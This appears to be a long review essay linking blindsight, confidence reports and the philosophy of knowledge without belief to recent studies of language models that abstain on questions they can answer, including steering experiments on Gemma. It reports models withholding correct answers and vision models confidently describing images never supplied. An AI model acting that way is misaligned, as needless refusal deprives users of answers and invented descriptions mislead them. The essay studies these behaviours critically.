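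The networks match the prefrontal experiments less closely. Noise in the last shared layer reduced meta-d′ more than d′, but a simulated lesion there caused no selective loss of confidence. Webb and colleagues point out that the units for choice and confidence were mixed in that layer, and that nothing in the training encouraged units with similar functions to sit side by side. Their networks also lacked the feedback connections of a real brain. So Webb's result weakens the inference that bad confidence reports mean a damaged confidence area, but it does not explain how a small injection in area 9 can impair bets on some memories and not others.

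### Confidence as evidence of experience

Some researchers go further and treat confidence reports as evidence of what a subject consciously sees. One reason is that people with blindsight usually call their correct answers guesses, and when they do express confidence, it often doesn't match their accuracy. Higher-order thought theories offer another reason, because they make consciousness depend on a form of metacognition, as *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) explains. If such a theory is right, a subject that fails to monitor its own perception could also lack the conscious experience.

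In *Deflating inflation*, the philosopher Greyson Abid argues that people can have confidence without visual experience, and visual experience without confidence. Someone whose eyes are firmly shut may be confident about what is in front of them, while a student absorbed in Descartes may lose confidence in every perceptual judgement and still see. Abid mainly asks for an independent reason to link confidence to experience, because anyone who relies on a higher-order theory for that link has assumed the conclusion.

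Abid targets experiments in which Hakwan Lau and colleagues found people overconfident about things they saw poorly. When other shapes crowded a shape at the edge of vision, people were worse at judging its orientation but more confident in their wrong answers than without the crowding. In a related experiment, people claimed too often to see faint patterns at the edge of vision, even with feedback after every trial. Lau's group took this resistance to feedback as a sign that the patterns really looked that way. Abid replies that superstitions also resist feedback, though nobody regards them as part of vision.

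The examples of closed eyes and Descartes are extreme, and they show only that confidence and experience can each occur without the other. Confidence can still be informative about experience if the link between them is imperfect, but researchers have to establish that link first. They can do this in people, who can also describe what they experience. G.Y., for example, reported on his awareness as well as betting, whereas researchers have only the bets from a monkey.

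Webb's undamaged networks are another reason not to treat good confidence reports as sufficient evidence of visual experience. Their confidence followed their accuracy about as well as signal detection theory allows, but hardly anyone would conclude that a small digit classifier has visual experiences.

Pennartz and colleagues give metacognition a smaller role, as part of one of six indicators of consciousness in animals. The others are goal-directed behaviour, brain structures that can combine information from different senses, memory for particular episodes, susceptibility to illusions, and certain kinds of spatial behaviour. They would combine all six into a graded score, and they warn that failing an indicator does not prove that consciousness is absent. A monkey that bets badly for two hours after an injection, but recognises pictures and works for juice as usual, would score only slightly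 lower.

Monkeys that may have lost visual experience after damage to V1 never made a confidence report, so the evidence is missing where it is most needed. The monkeys with good evidence of impaired confidence reports mostly had prefrontal damage or disruption, and nobody suspected that they had failed to see the pictures.

### Radford's examinee

Whether the monkeys *know* the answers is a separate question, and philosophers have argued about a similar human case since the 1960s. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Most philosophers now think a further condition is needed, but few have questioned whether knowledge requires belief.

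In a 1966 example by Colin Radford, as Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, a French Canadian named Jean earnestly insists that he knows no English history, and a man named Tom quizzes him on it. Jean gets many dates right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, and is surprised because he felt that he was guessing. Radford held that Jean knew the date but did not believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, Radford called it knowledge because the examinee gave too many correct answers for it to be luck, and so must have learned the dates and never forgotten them.

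Critics have disputed both parts of this claim. Some deny that the examinee knows the answer, because someone who thinks their answer is a guess has no justification for believing it. In 1969, David Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test any theory.

In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) presented their version of the case to people who were not philosophers. A student named Kate has studied the date thoroughly, but she panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. She can't recall the date and writes "1603" as a guess. Of thirty passers-by on a university campus, 87% said that Kate knew the date, while 37% of another thirty said that she believed it. Over five different stories, the figures were 77% and 41%.

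In one of their checks, the question was whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 77% said yes. The gap therefore depends partly on the word "believe", although Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "think" to mean something like "suspect".

They explain the gap with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. On this view, Kate knows the date because she has it stored and can use it. To believe it, she would have to use it fairly consistently in what she says, feels and writes. Another of their stories is about Tim, a self-deceived husband who has ample evidence of his wife's affair and grows anxious when she comes home late, but angrily denies that anything is wrong. Of the respondents, 87% said that Tim knew about the affair and 67% said that he believed it was happening.

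Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, accept that Kate knows but argue that she also believes. On their account, the relevant kind of belief is information available to the mind, which a person can have without consciously endorsing it, even while asleep. Kate's panic only masks her belief, as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

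They first repeated the survey, asking the same people both questions, and about half still said that Kate knew but did not believe. Then they defined "believe" as still holding the information in mind, even without access to it, and 61% said that she both knew and believed. That definition nearly determines the answer. In a subtler version, they kept the question about Kate unchanged but first asked about Dave, who had studied just as hard and was sleeping through the exam. Most people said that Dave believed the date, and 47% then said that Kate both knew and believed it. This is better evidence that "believe" has two senses, though fewer people gave that answer.

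Schwitzgebel (2013) sees some agreement behind these disputes. Knowledge seems to require some psychological connection to the fact, but a weaker one than a belief that shapes everything a person does. Nobody has yet specified that connection well.

### The monkey that touches the light

Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys located the lights with over 90% accuracy, which can't be luck, so by Radford's reasoning they knew where the lights were, even though they touched the "no light" square after similar flashes.

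But the comparison with the examinee is imperfect. Jean gave an answer and doubted it, whereas the monkeys located some flashes in one task and denied others in another. The localisation task always included a light, so the monkeys had to know only where it was, not whether there was one. Also, a monkey that touches the square is reporting that there was no light, not that it lacked knowledge of one. In this respect it is less like Kate than like Tim, who rejects what he has evidence for. A monkey that recognises a picture and then bets low is much closer to Kate.

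Those who deny that the examinee knows would probably also deny that the monkey knows, and some have an additional reason. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* argues that perception justifies beliefs about the world only if it is conscious, so a person with blindsight should withhold belief. On that view, a monkey that locates a light without experiencing it is guessing very well. Reliabilists, who count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, could count the monkey's belief as justified because it answers correctly 90% of the time. Applying the paper's view requires knowing whether the monkey experienced the light, which none of the experiments has settled.

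On David Lewis's account, as *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome* describes it, a person knows something when their evidence rules out every relevant situation in which it is false. Any situation to which they give a non-negligible probability is relevant. A timid student can meet this standard without believing the answer. A monkey that touches the square presumably gives the blank screen a high probability. If a blank sometimes produces the same noisy evidence as a faint light, the monkey's evidence doesn't rule out the blank. The monkey then doesn't know that there was a light, however confident it is, because its signal is poor.

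For Rose and Schaffer, it matters whether the information is still available to the monkey's mind. Muscimol fits the idea of a mask well because it wears off within hours and the monkey can bet normally on another day. V1 damage is permanent, but that alone does not rule out a mask, since a glass that stays packed forever is still fragile. However, nothing suggests that a monkey with V1 damage could ever report the light, whereas Kate can recall the date that afternoon.

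The distinction between capacity and tendency fits these results most easily. A monkey without V1 can use the position of a light when the task forces a choice, but it does not tend to do so when it may answer "no light". A reader of Myers-Schulz's blog post *Knowing that P without believing that P* suggested that human blindsight has this form, and Myers-Schulz agreed that it was an interesting example of knowledge without belief.

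The account also allows for degrees, which are needed to describe the later monkeys. When Yoshida and Isa's monkeys could keep still instead of looking at a light, they looked at only about half the lights, so they had the capacity but only about half the tendency. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the monkey believes there was a light.

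## 2025 and 2026: language models that answer correctly in one format and disclaim the answer in another

A large language model, a program trained to predict text, can also reply "unknown" or "I don't know" to a question when those replies are permitted, yet answer the same question correctly when they aren't. The two formats resemble the yes-no and forced-choice tasks that Cowey and Stoerig gave their monkeys. Unlike a monkey, a model normally starts each test with no memory of the last one, so experimenters can ask it exactly the same question in both formats without any effect of practice.

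### "Unknown" as a third answer

The most detailed study of this behaviour is *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues. They first posted it in July 2025 and have since added newer models. They gave three commercial models logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and a conclusion to judge true or false after reasoning step by step. The puzzles came from FLD, an artificial set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. Each set supplied 250 true conclusions and 250 false ones, so every puzzle had a definite answer. The models did the puzzles with only "True" and "False" as options, and again with "Unknown" added.

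| Model | Puzzles | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | "Unknown" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

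On average, adding "Unknown" as an answer lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it on 34.5% of puzzles. When Ling and colleagues repeated those puzzles three times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on about two thirds of them, compared with the 8% expected if each attempt were independent. The models chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct, doing so 85.1% of the time on 600 other puzzles in which the facts left the conclusion open.

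The experimenters then repeated the declined puzzles without the "Unknown" option and told the models to choose true or false. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate follow-up, the models had to say whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the puzzle was too difficult for them or because it was unanswerable. They said it was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the puzzle set. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer puzzles they had called unanswerable.

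The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted by a partner company, and they note that these perform very differently from the public versions.

### How many of the declined puzzles did the models know?

If we correct for lucky guesses, as with Yoshida and Isa's monkeys, 66% correct means that the models knew the answers to about a third of the puzzles they had declined. Ling and colleagues give the same estimate. The share varied from about 5% to 67% between models and puzzle sets. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with by far the most abstentions. When forced to choose, that model was right on 52.5% of the puzzles it had declined, which is not detectably better than guessing.

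The follow-up also gave the models more help than a plain forced choice would. It came in the same conversation, so the models got a second attempt. It included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the puzzle "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", which indicated that an answer existed.

The first two runs allow an estimate without this help, if we assume that adding "Unknown" changed the results only on the puzzles where the models chose it. Accuracy should then have fallen by one point for each point of abstention if the models would otherwise have got all of those puzzles right, and by half a point if they would only have guessed. It fell by 19.8 points for 34.5 points of abstention, or 0.57 per point. On this assumption, the models would have been right on about 57% of the puzzles they declined, but would have known the answers to only about 15% of them.

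The assumption that guesses are right half the time may also be wrong. A model that can't find a proof may answer "false" because that is the closest available reply to "this doesn't follow". If more of the declined puzzles had false conclusions than true ones, a model with this habit would score above 50% without knowing any of the answers.

### What "Unknown" means in a logic puzzle

In both puzzle sets, "Unknown" is the correct label when the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. The label describes the puzzle, so a wrong "Unknown" may reflect a logical error rather than low confidence. Choosing it is more like a monkey touching the "no light" square than like one making a low bet.

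One of Ling's examples shows the difference. Jack is an employee or a wage earner, all employees and wage earners are human, and Jack is either a human or a phone. So Jack is not a phone, and the conclusion that he is "a thing and an iPhone" is false. When GPT-5.4-nano was allowed to answer "Uncertain" (FOLIO's word for "Unknown"), it did so, reasoning that nothing in the facts forces Jack to be an iPhone. Ling and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching the right answer and then withholding it. But the model never took the step that rules out the iPhone, so "Uncertain" is the proper answer given its reasoning. When it had only two answers to choose from, it chose "false", which happened to be correct.

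In a second example, from FLD, the same model found a five-step proof when it had to choose between true and false. When "Unknown" was also available, it wrote that no fact supplied a link it needed, and stopped looking. The extra option seems to have made the model search less thoroughly, so it may not have had the solution when it answered "Unknown". Offering "Unknown" late, as the moving-dot experiments did with the sure bet, would let models finish their reasoning before they see that option.

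The special meaning of "Unknown" also weakens the result about blame. The models chose the explanation that the information given is "genuinely insufficient to determine any correct answer", which is close to the definition of "Unknown" in these puzzles. A model that picks this explanation is consistent with its earlier answer, whether or not it has any insight into its own abilities.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose that word almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. However, the FLD instructions still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so the unrelated word was the only label left for "undetermined", and the models evidently used it that way. To show that any extra option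 triggers abstention, experimenters would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instructions.

The study includes four sets of multiple-choice questions, on science, medicine, logic and general knowledge, where one of four options was always right, so "Unknown" could mean little except that the model didn't know. Offering "Unknown" on these questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of one set right, yet chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of it. The models used "Unknown" heavily only where it could also describe the puzzle.

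### Where in the model "Unknown" appears

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the probabilities of the next word. Ling and colleagues argue that the correct answer is present in the middle layers and that later layers override it. They tested this with a logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to each earlier layer to show which words score highest there. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, offering "Unknown" as an option raised that word's score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers.

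This probe measured only the score for "Unknown", not the scores for "true" or "false", so it doesn't show that the middle layers held the right answer. The later layers also play a large part in choosing the output word, so one might expect the score of any newly permitted word to rise there. The models' written reasoning doesn't clearly show that they had the right answer either. A second program checked the reasoning on the declined puzzles and found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite conclusion in 37.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ling and colleagues acknowledge both limits in an appendix.

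The comparison between versions of Olmo is more informative. The score for "Unknown" rose by 11.7 (on a logarithmic scale) in the version with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good replies. It rose by 5.4 in the untuned version and by 0.6 in a version trained from the untuned one by reinforcement learning alone. Tests of the Gemma 4 family also suggest that instruction tuning increases abstention. In the two smallest sizes, the tuned models abstained more than the untuned ones, and on FLD each point of accuracy gained through tuning came with roughly one point of extra abstention. In the two largest sizes, tuned and untuned models abstained almost equally often, partly because the tuned models abstained less as they grew and partly because the untuned ones abstained more. Ling and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less affected therefore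 holds only for the tuned models.

### "I don't know" about questions of fact

Factual questions are a better test of whether models disclaim what they know, because "I don't know" then refers to the model's own knowledge, and a blind guess is almost never right. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. They told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and asked for a best guess after every such reply.

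GPT-5 mini declined 71% of the questions. The published rates imply that it then answered about 36% of these correctly, so it had withheld more than half of the correct answers it could give. This is much better evidence that a model can disclaim answers it can produce than the logic puzzles are.

The disclaimers were still informative. GPT-5 mini was right on 78% of the questions it answered, more than twice its rate on those it declined. It behaved like a monkey that has become cautious but still opts out mainly when its evidence is weak. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite declined 30% of the questions and was right on about 31% of those, compared with 68% of the ones it answered. Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, declined 99.8% of the questions when given the instruction, although without it the model had answered almost all of them and been right on about a third.

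Newer and much stronger models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2%. When the experimenters replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 11.1 percentage points in Astra and 10.8 in Fable, and by less in the others.

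Based on the published rates, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered when a right answer was available. Sol answered nearly everything and was right on about 58%, so it gave more correct answers in total. If Astra knew at least as much about the Arctic as Sol did, it withheld correct answers to more than a fifth of the questions. This is an inference from Sol's results, because Astra was never made to guess. Repeating the test without the option to abstain would be an easy way to settle this.

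### Where a disclaimer can come from

A model's "I don't know" may not depend on its confidence. The table lists four possible sources of this response and an observation that would point to each.

| Source | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | Confidence measured without the option predicts which questions the model declines, and higher stakes make it decline more |
| A habit learned in training | A further stage of training changes how often the model declines but not how often it is right when forced to answer |
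| A cue in the prompt | Rewording the permitted replies changes how often the model declines, with the questions and the stakes unchanged |
| A role the model is playing | The disclaimer disappears when someone asks the same question outside the role |

GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA suggest that confidence plays some part in abstention, since the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring confidence when models cannot abstain, then using it to predict when they will abstain on the same questions. Stakes have a weaker effect. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Rewarding abstention had a much larger effect than penalizing errors.

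Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested separately how the reward for abstaining and the wording of the prompt affected abstention. Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models a prompt that stated a scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and an abstention earned a stated amount. If that amount was 0.75, for example, a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 75%. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

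For these models the wording is clearly a cue, and it has a far larger effect than the stakes. A model that gave every answer less than an even chance of being right would also abstain at all these rewards. But these models answered most of the questions when the line was missing, and the line can't have changed their chance of being right.

With the extra line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions but got more than 80% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer every question. Their choices of which questions to answer were therefore not random. Moon found no clear sign that choosing the same number of answers by the models' own estimates of whether they were true would have given higher accuracy. In the terms used for the monkeys, the line drastically lowered the confidence level but left at least part of the metacognitive sensitivity intact.

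Other people's statements can also act as cues. According to *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply in the conversation lowered one model's abstention by 31.9 points, while a user who insisted on a claim raised another model's by 41.3 points. The paper acknowledges a simpler possible explanation for the increase. The user was asking the model to confirm the claim, and the model may have abstained because it couldn't.

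*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a single puzzle that lacked a necessary sentence, and the model then abstained more often on other unanswerable questions. Training on the solvable version instead, with the sentence restored, left abstention near its original level. By contrast, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained, even on mathematical problems with missing information. Those models are now old, but the result fits the contrast between the versions of Olmo, in which instruction tuning raised the score for "Unknown" and reinforcement learning alone hardly did.

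A habit and a cue can both contribute to a model's disclaimer, because training may make the model respond to the cue. To separate their contributions, researchers would have to give the same reworded prompts to one model before and after each stage of training, and check that its accuracy on forced answers had not changed.

Assigning a model a role can produce the sharpest dissociation. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play a game character who overhears a conversation in a language the character doesn't know. The models could read the conversation. A companion then asked the character what the others had said. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost never revealed the content in the character's reply, and Claude Opus 5.5 seldom did. When Zhang asked for a translation in a separate test, these models gave the hidden details at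 least 92% of the time. Most of the smaller open models regularly had the character reveal what it could not have understood.

When a model plays an ignorant character, the character's ignorance is not a failure of the model's self-knowledge. Disclaimers are harder to interpret when no one has assigned a role, because an ordinary chat assistant may still follow a pattern of modest replies learned from examples. One way to look for this would be to ask the model to write an answer key instead of answering as an assistant. If the disclaimers disappeared and the answers were correct, low confidence would be a poor explanation for the disclaimers.

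### Models that describe an image they never received

Vision models, which take pictures as well as text, often make the opposite error and answer confidently when they lack the information. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying any. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. A likely reason, given in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), is that the training data never include a question whose image is absent or doesn't match.

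A model that describes a missing image may have failed to register that the image was missing, so a false description alone does not show a dissociation. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, therefore examined the internal activity of nine open vision models as they answered questions about a plain black image. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell the black image from a real one at least 99% of the time. Yet in 28.1% of 9,000 tests, the models invented an answer even though the black image had measurably affected their output probabilities. In 47.8%, they refused or pointed out the problem. Results varied widely by model. Two from the Qwen3-VL series refused in 93% to 98% of tests, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%.

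These models carry information about the missing image but answer as if they had seen it, whereas the monkeys without V1 carried information about a light but responded as if there had been none. Hong and Quan caution that their classifier shows only that the information is present. The model may never use it, so the result doesn't establish that the model knew the image was blank.

Permitting models to say "I don't know" made some withhold correct answers, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro withhold mostly invented ones. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models videos of moving objects, some of which hid the outcome or stopped before it. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of the unanswerable videos, up from 30%, and GPT-5 Pro on 64%, up from 18%. Their accuracy on the answerable videos hardly changed,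 and they wrongly declined fewer than 5% of those.

Telling a model to guess can also affect how well it answers. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of image questions without the images. It scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when it answered as though the image were there. A forced guess can therefore underestimate what a model can answer, so a low score after a disclaimer is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems.

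## 2026: changing a model's confidence signals compared with silencing a brain area

A model's confidence in an answer may predict whether it declines the question without causing it to decline, since an obscure topic could affect both. Researchers had the same problem with the pulvinar recordings and addressed it by silencing the neurons. The nearest equivalent for a language model is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the relationship between confidence and abstention in four models, then steered one of them.

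### The questions GPT-4o declined

Kumaran's team turned difficult factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model answered 1,000 of them, then answered the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o, by then an old model, got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong.

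If GPT-4o had kept its original answers, it would have been right on 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or about 60%. This assumption is roughly sound, because its original answer still ranked first among the four real options 82% of the time.

Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time, but some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, they included "Golden Gate" and Linus Pauling, who died in 1994. A model that rules out two options and guesses between the other two is right half the time. The estimated share of withheld answers that GPT-4o could have given without guessing is nearly half if guesses are right 25% of the time, but about a fifth if they are right 50% of the time.

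The prompt also encouraged the model to decline. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, followed by "It's better to be safe than sorry." Choosing the fifth option could therefore mean "none of these is right", much as "Unknown" could describe the puzzle in Ling's experiments.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer when it had to answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. This measure predicted when GPT-4o would decline to answer much better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

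Even so, GPT-4o chose poorly which questions to decline. It was right on 69% of those it answered, only about ten points above its estimated accuracy on those it declined. If we treat answering as a high bet, phi is only 0.10. Its confidence was more informative than its choices, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error about 75% of the time. Under the equal-spread model, if it had declined the 566 answers with the lowest confidence, it would have been right on roughly 82% of the rest. Even without any intervention, then, GPT-4o's decisions to decline did not use much of the information in its confidence.

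### How the steering worked

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so Kumaran's team used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They gave Gemma questions with the abstention option and recorded its activity at each layer just before it chose.
2. They kept only the questions it had answered correctly and ranked them by margin, which is the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
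3. They took 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular option number.
4. They averaged the activity in each group and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. The difference is the high-confidence vector, and reversing its sign gives the low-confidence vector.
5. They scaled the vector to between 1.5% and 6% of the usual size of the activity and added it at one layer while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

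Both groups contained only correct answers, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. But it may represent more than confidence, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 12% in one group and 27% in the other. The low-confidence vector may therefore partly push the model directly towards the fifth option, abstaining.

Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it declined 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Between those two steering extremes, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

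### The missing control

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a result similar to the monkeys' extra escapes after pulvinar injections, but none similar to their unchanged accuracy when they had to answer. Without steering, Gemma was 55.1% accurate when it had to answer, but the paper doesn't report this accuracy with steering.

The high-confidence results are a partial substitute. When steered toward high confidence, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right, which is close to 55.1%, so this steering probably did little harm to its answers. The low-confidence results matter more for a comparison with the monkeys, but Gemma answered only a third of the questions when steered toward low confidence.

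Under low-confidence steering, Gemma was right on only 59.2% of the third of questions it still answered, which is surprisingly low. Unsteered, it was right on 60.5% of the questions it answered, according to the paper, although the published shares of right and wrong answers imply 57%. Steering made Gemma decline more than twice as many questions but improved its accuracy on the rest little or not at all. Gemma's confidence is a weak guide to its accuracy, but by the same rough calculation as for GPT-4o, declining the two thirds of questions it was least confident about should have left it right on about 68% of the others.

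The extra abstentions may have had little to do with which answers were wrong, as with the hypothetical monkey that kept its old rule but added escapes at random. Alternatively, the steering may have made some answers worse, cancelling out the benefit of declining the harder questions. Steering Gemma in the same way without offering the fifth option would distinguish these explanations.

The match with the pulvinar result is therefore incomplete. Both interventions changed the confidence level, but only the monkeys demonstrably kept their performance.

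### Shifted confidence or a changed policy?

Steering could increase abstention by lowering the model's confidence or by raising the confidence it requires before answering. In the monkey studies, these correspond to weaker evidence and a stricter threshold. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

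The researchers measured the change in confidence by how much probability steering moved from the abstention option to the best real answer. They measured the change in policy by how much steering changed Gemma's likelihood of abstaining at a given level of confidence in its best answer. They attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to shifted confidence and 26.2% to changed policy, and conclude that steering left the policy largely unchanged.

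The percentages are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, because the measure of confidence overlaps too much with the decision it is meant to explain. In this experiment Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer. A measure that includes the probability of abstaining will predict abstention whether the steering altered confidence, the policy or the model's tendency to choose the number 5. The equivalent in monkeys would be explaining the escapes by activity in the neurons that move the hand to the escape bar.

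Changing the instructions is a more direct way to change the policy. The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated percentage. Higher thresholds made it abstain more often and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. It was still too cautious, since at 80% confidence it was already as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

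The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran's team then tried 20 rewordings and used the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. The rule was the same in every wording, so a threshold estimated from Gemma's abstentions partly reflects how it responds to the chosen wording.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

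Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a design closer to post-decision wagering. A language model first answered a question. In a separate step, it saw its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another step, it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to abstain, which meant "I don't know".

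In this design, the model gives an answer with every disclaimer, so there is no need to estimate how it would have answered questions it declined. The results for SimpleQA questions follow, with phi calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct answers disclaimed | Wrong answers disclaimed | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 84.6% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 75.1% | 0.14 |
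| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% | 13.1% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% | 16.9% | 0.04 |

GPT-4o disclaimed almost two thirds of its correct answers, a clear case of a model producing a right answer and then withholding it. However, the prompt again warned that some questions had no correct option, and when Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's overall abstention rate fell from 72.2% to 34.6%.

A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would commit to an answer than of whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured both with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For correctness, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless rating scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the decision to commit than for correctness.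 The probability a model assigned to its answer showed no reliable difference of this kind.

If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, and a model committed to an answer whenever that estimate was high enough, the estimate would still predict commitment better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from four models' confidence ratings whatever the answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran interprets this remainder as a separate signal of readiness to commit, arguing that noise would have predicted neither.

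That argument holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. In the noisy-estimate account that Kumaran describes, the model abstains when the noisy estimate falls below a threshold. The noise then affects the decision too, so it should predict abstention but not correctness, which is the observed pattern. The result does establish that ratings and decisions share something unrelated to correctness. This could be a dedicated commitment signal or the kind of noise that reduces metacognitive sensitivity in the earlier model of the monkeys' bets.

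### Steering Gemma 4

Kumaran also found that a simple classifier could predict whether Gemma 4 31B would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, from activity recorded just after the answer, before the model was given the option to abstain. The best classifier for predicting whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66. The two classifiers used directions of activity that were almost at right angles, so moving the activity along one direction barely changes its position along the other.

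Kumaran made one steering vector by comparing activity after answers with the highest and lowest stated confidence, and a second by comparing answers with the highest and lowest answer probability. The two vectors overlapped, so Kumaran removed the shared part and added only the part specific to stated confidence, at 12% of the usual size of the activity, just before Gemma 4 chose whether to commit. Over 200 questions, steering toward low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. Steering with the part specific to answer probability also changed how often it abstained.

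Steering could not make the answers worse in this experiment, because Gemma 4 gave them before the steering began. The design itself removes one ambiguity of the Gemma 3 experiment. It is like injecting a monkey after it has chosen a picture and before it bets. The injection can't affect that choice, but it might affect the one on the next trial. To show that Gemma 4 can still answer while its confidence signal is disturbed, an experimenter would have to apply the steering before it answers.

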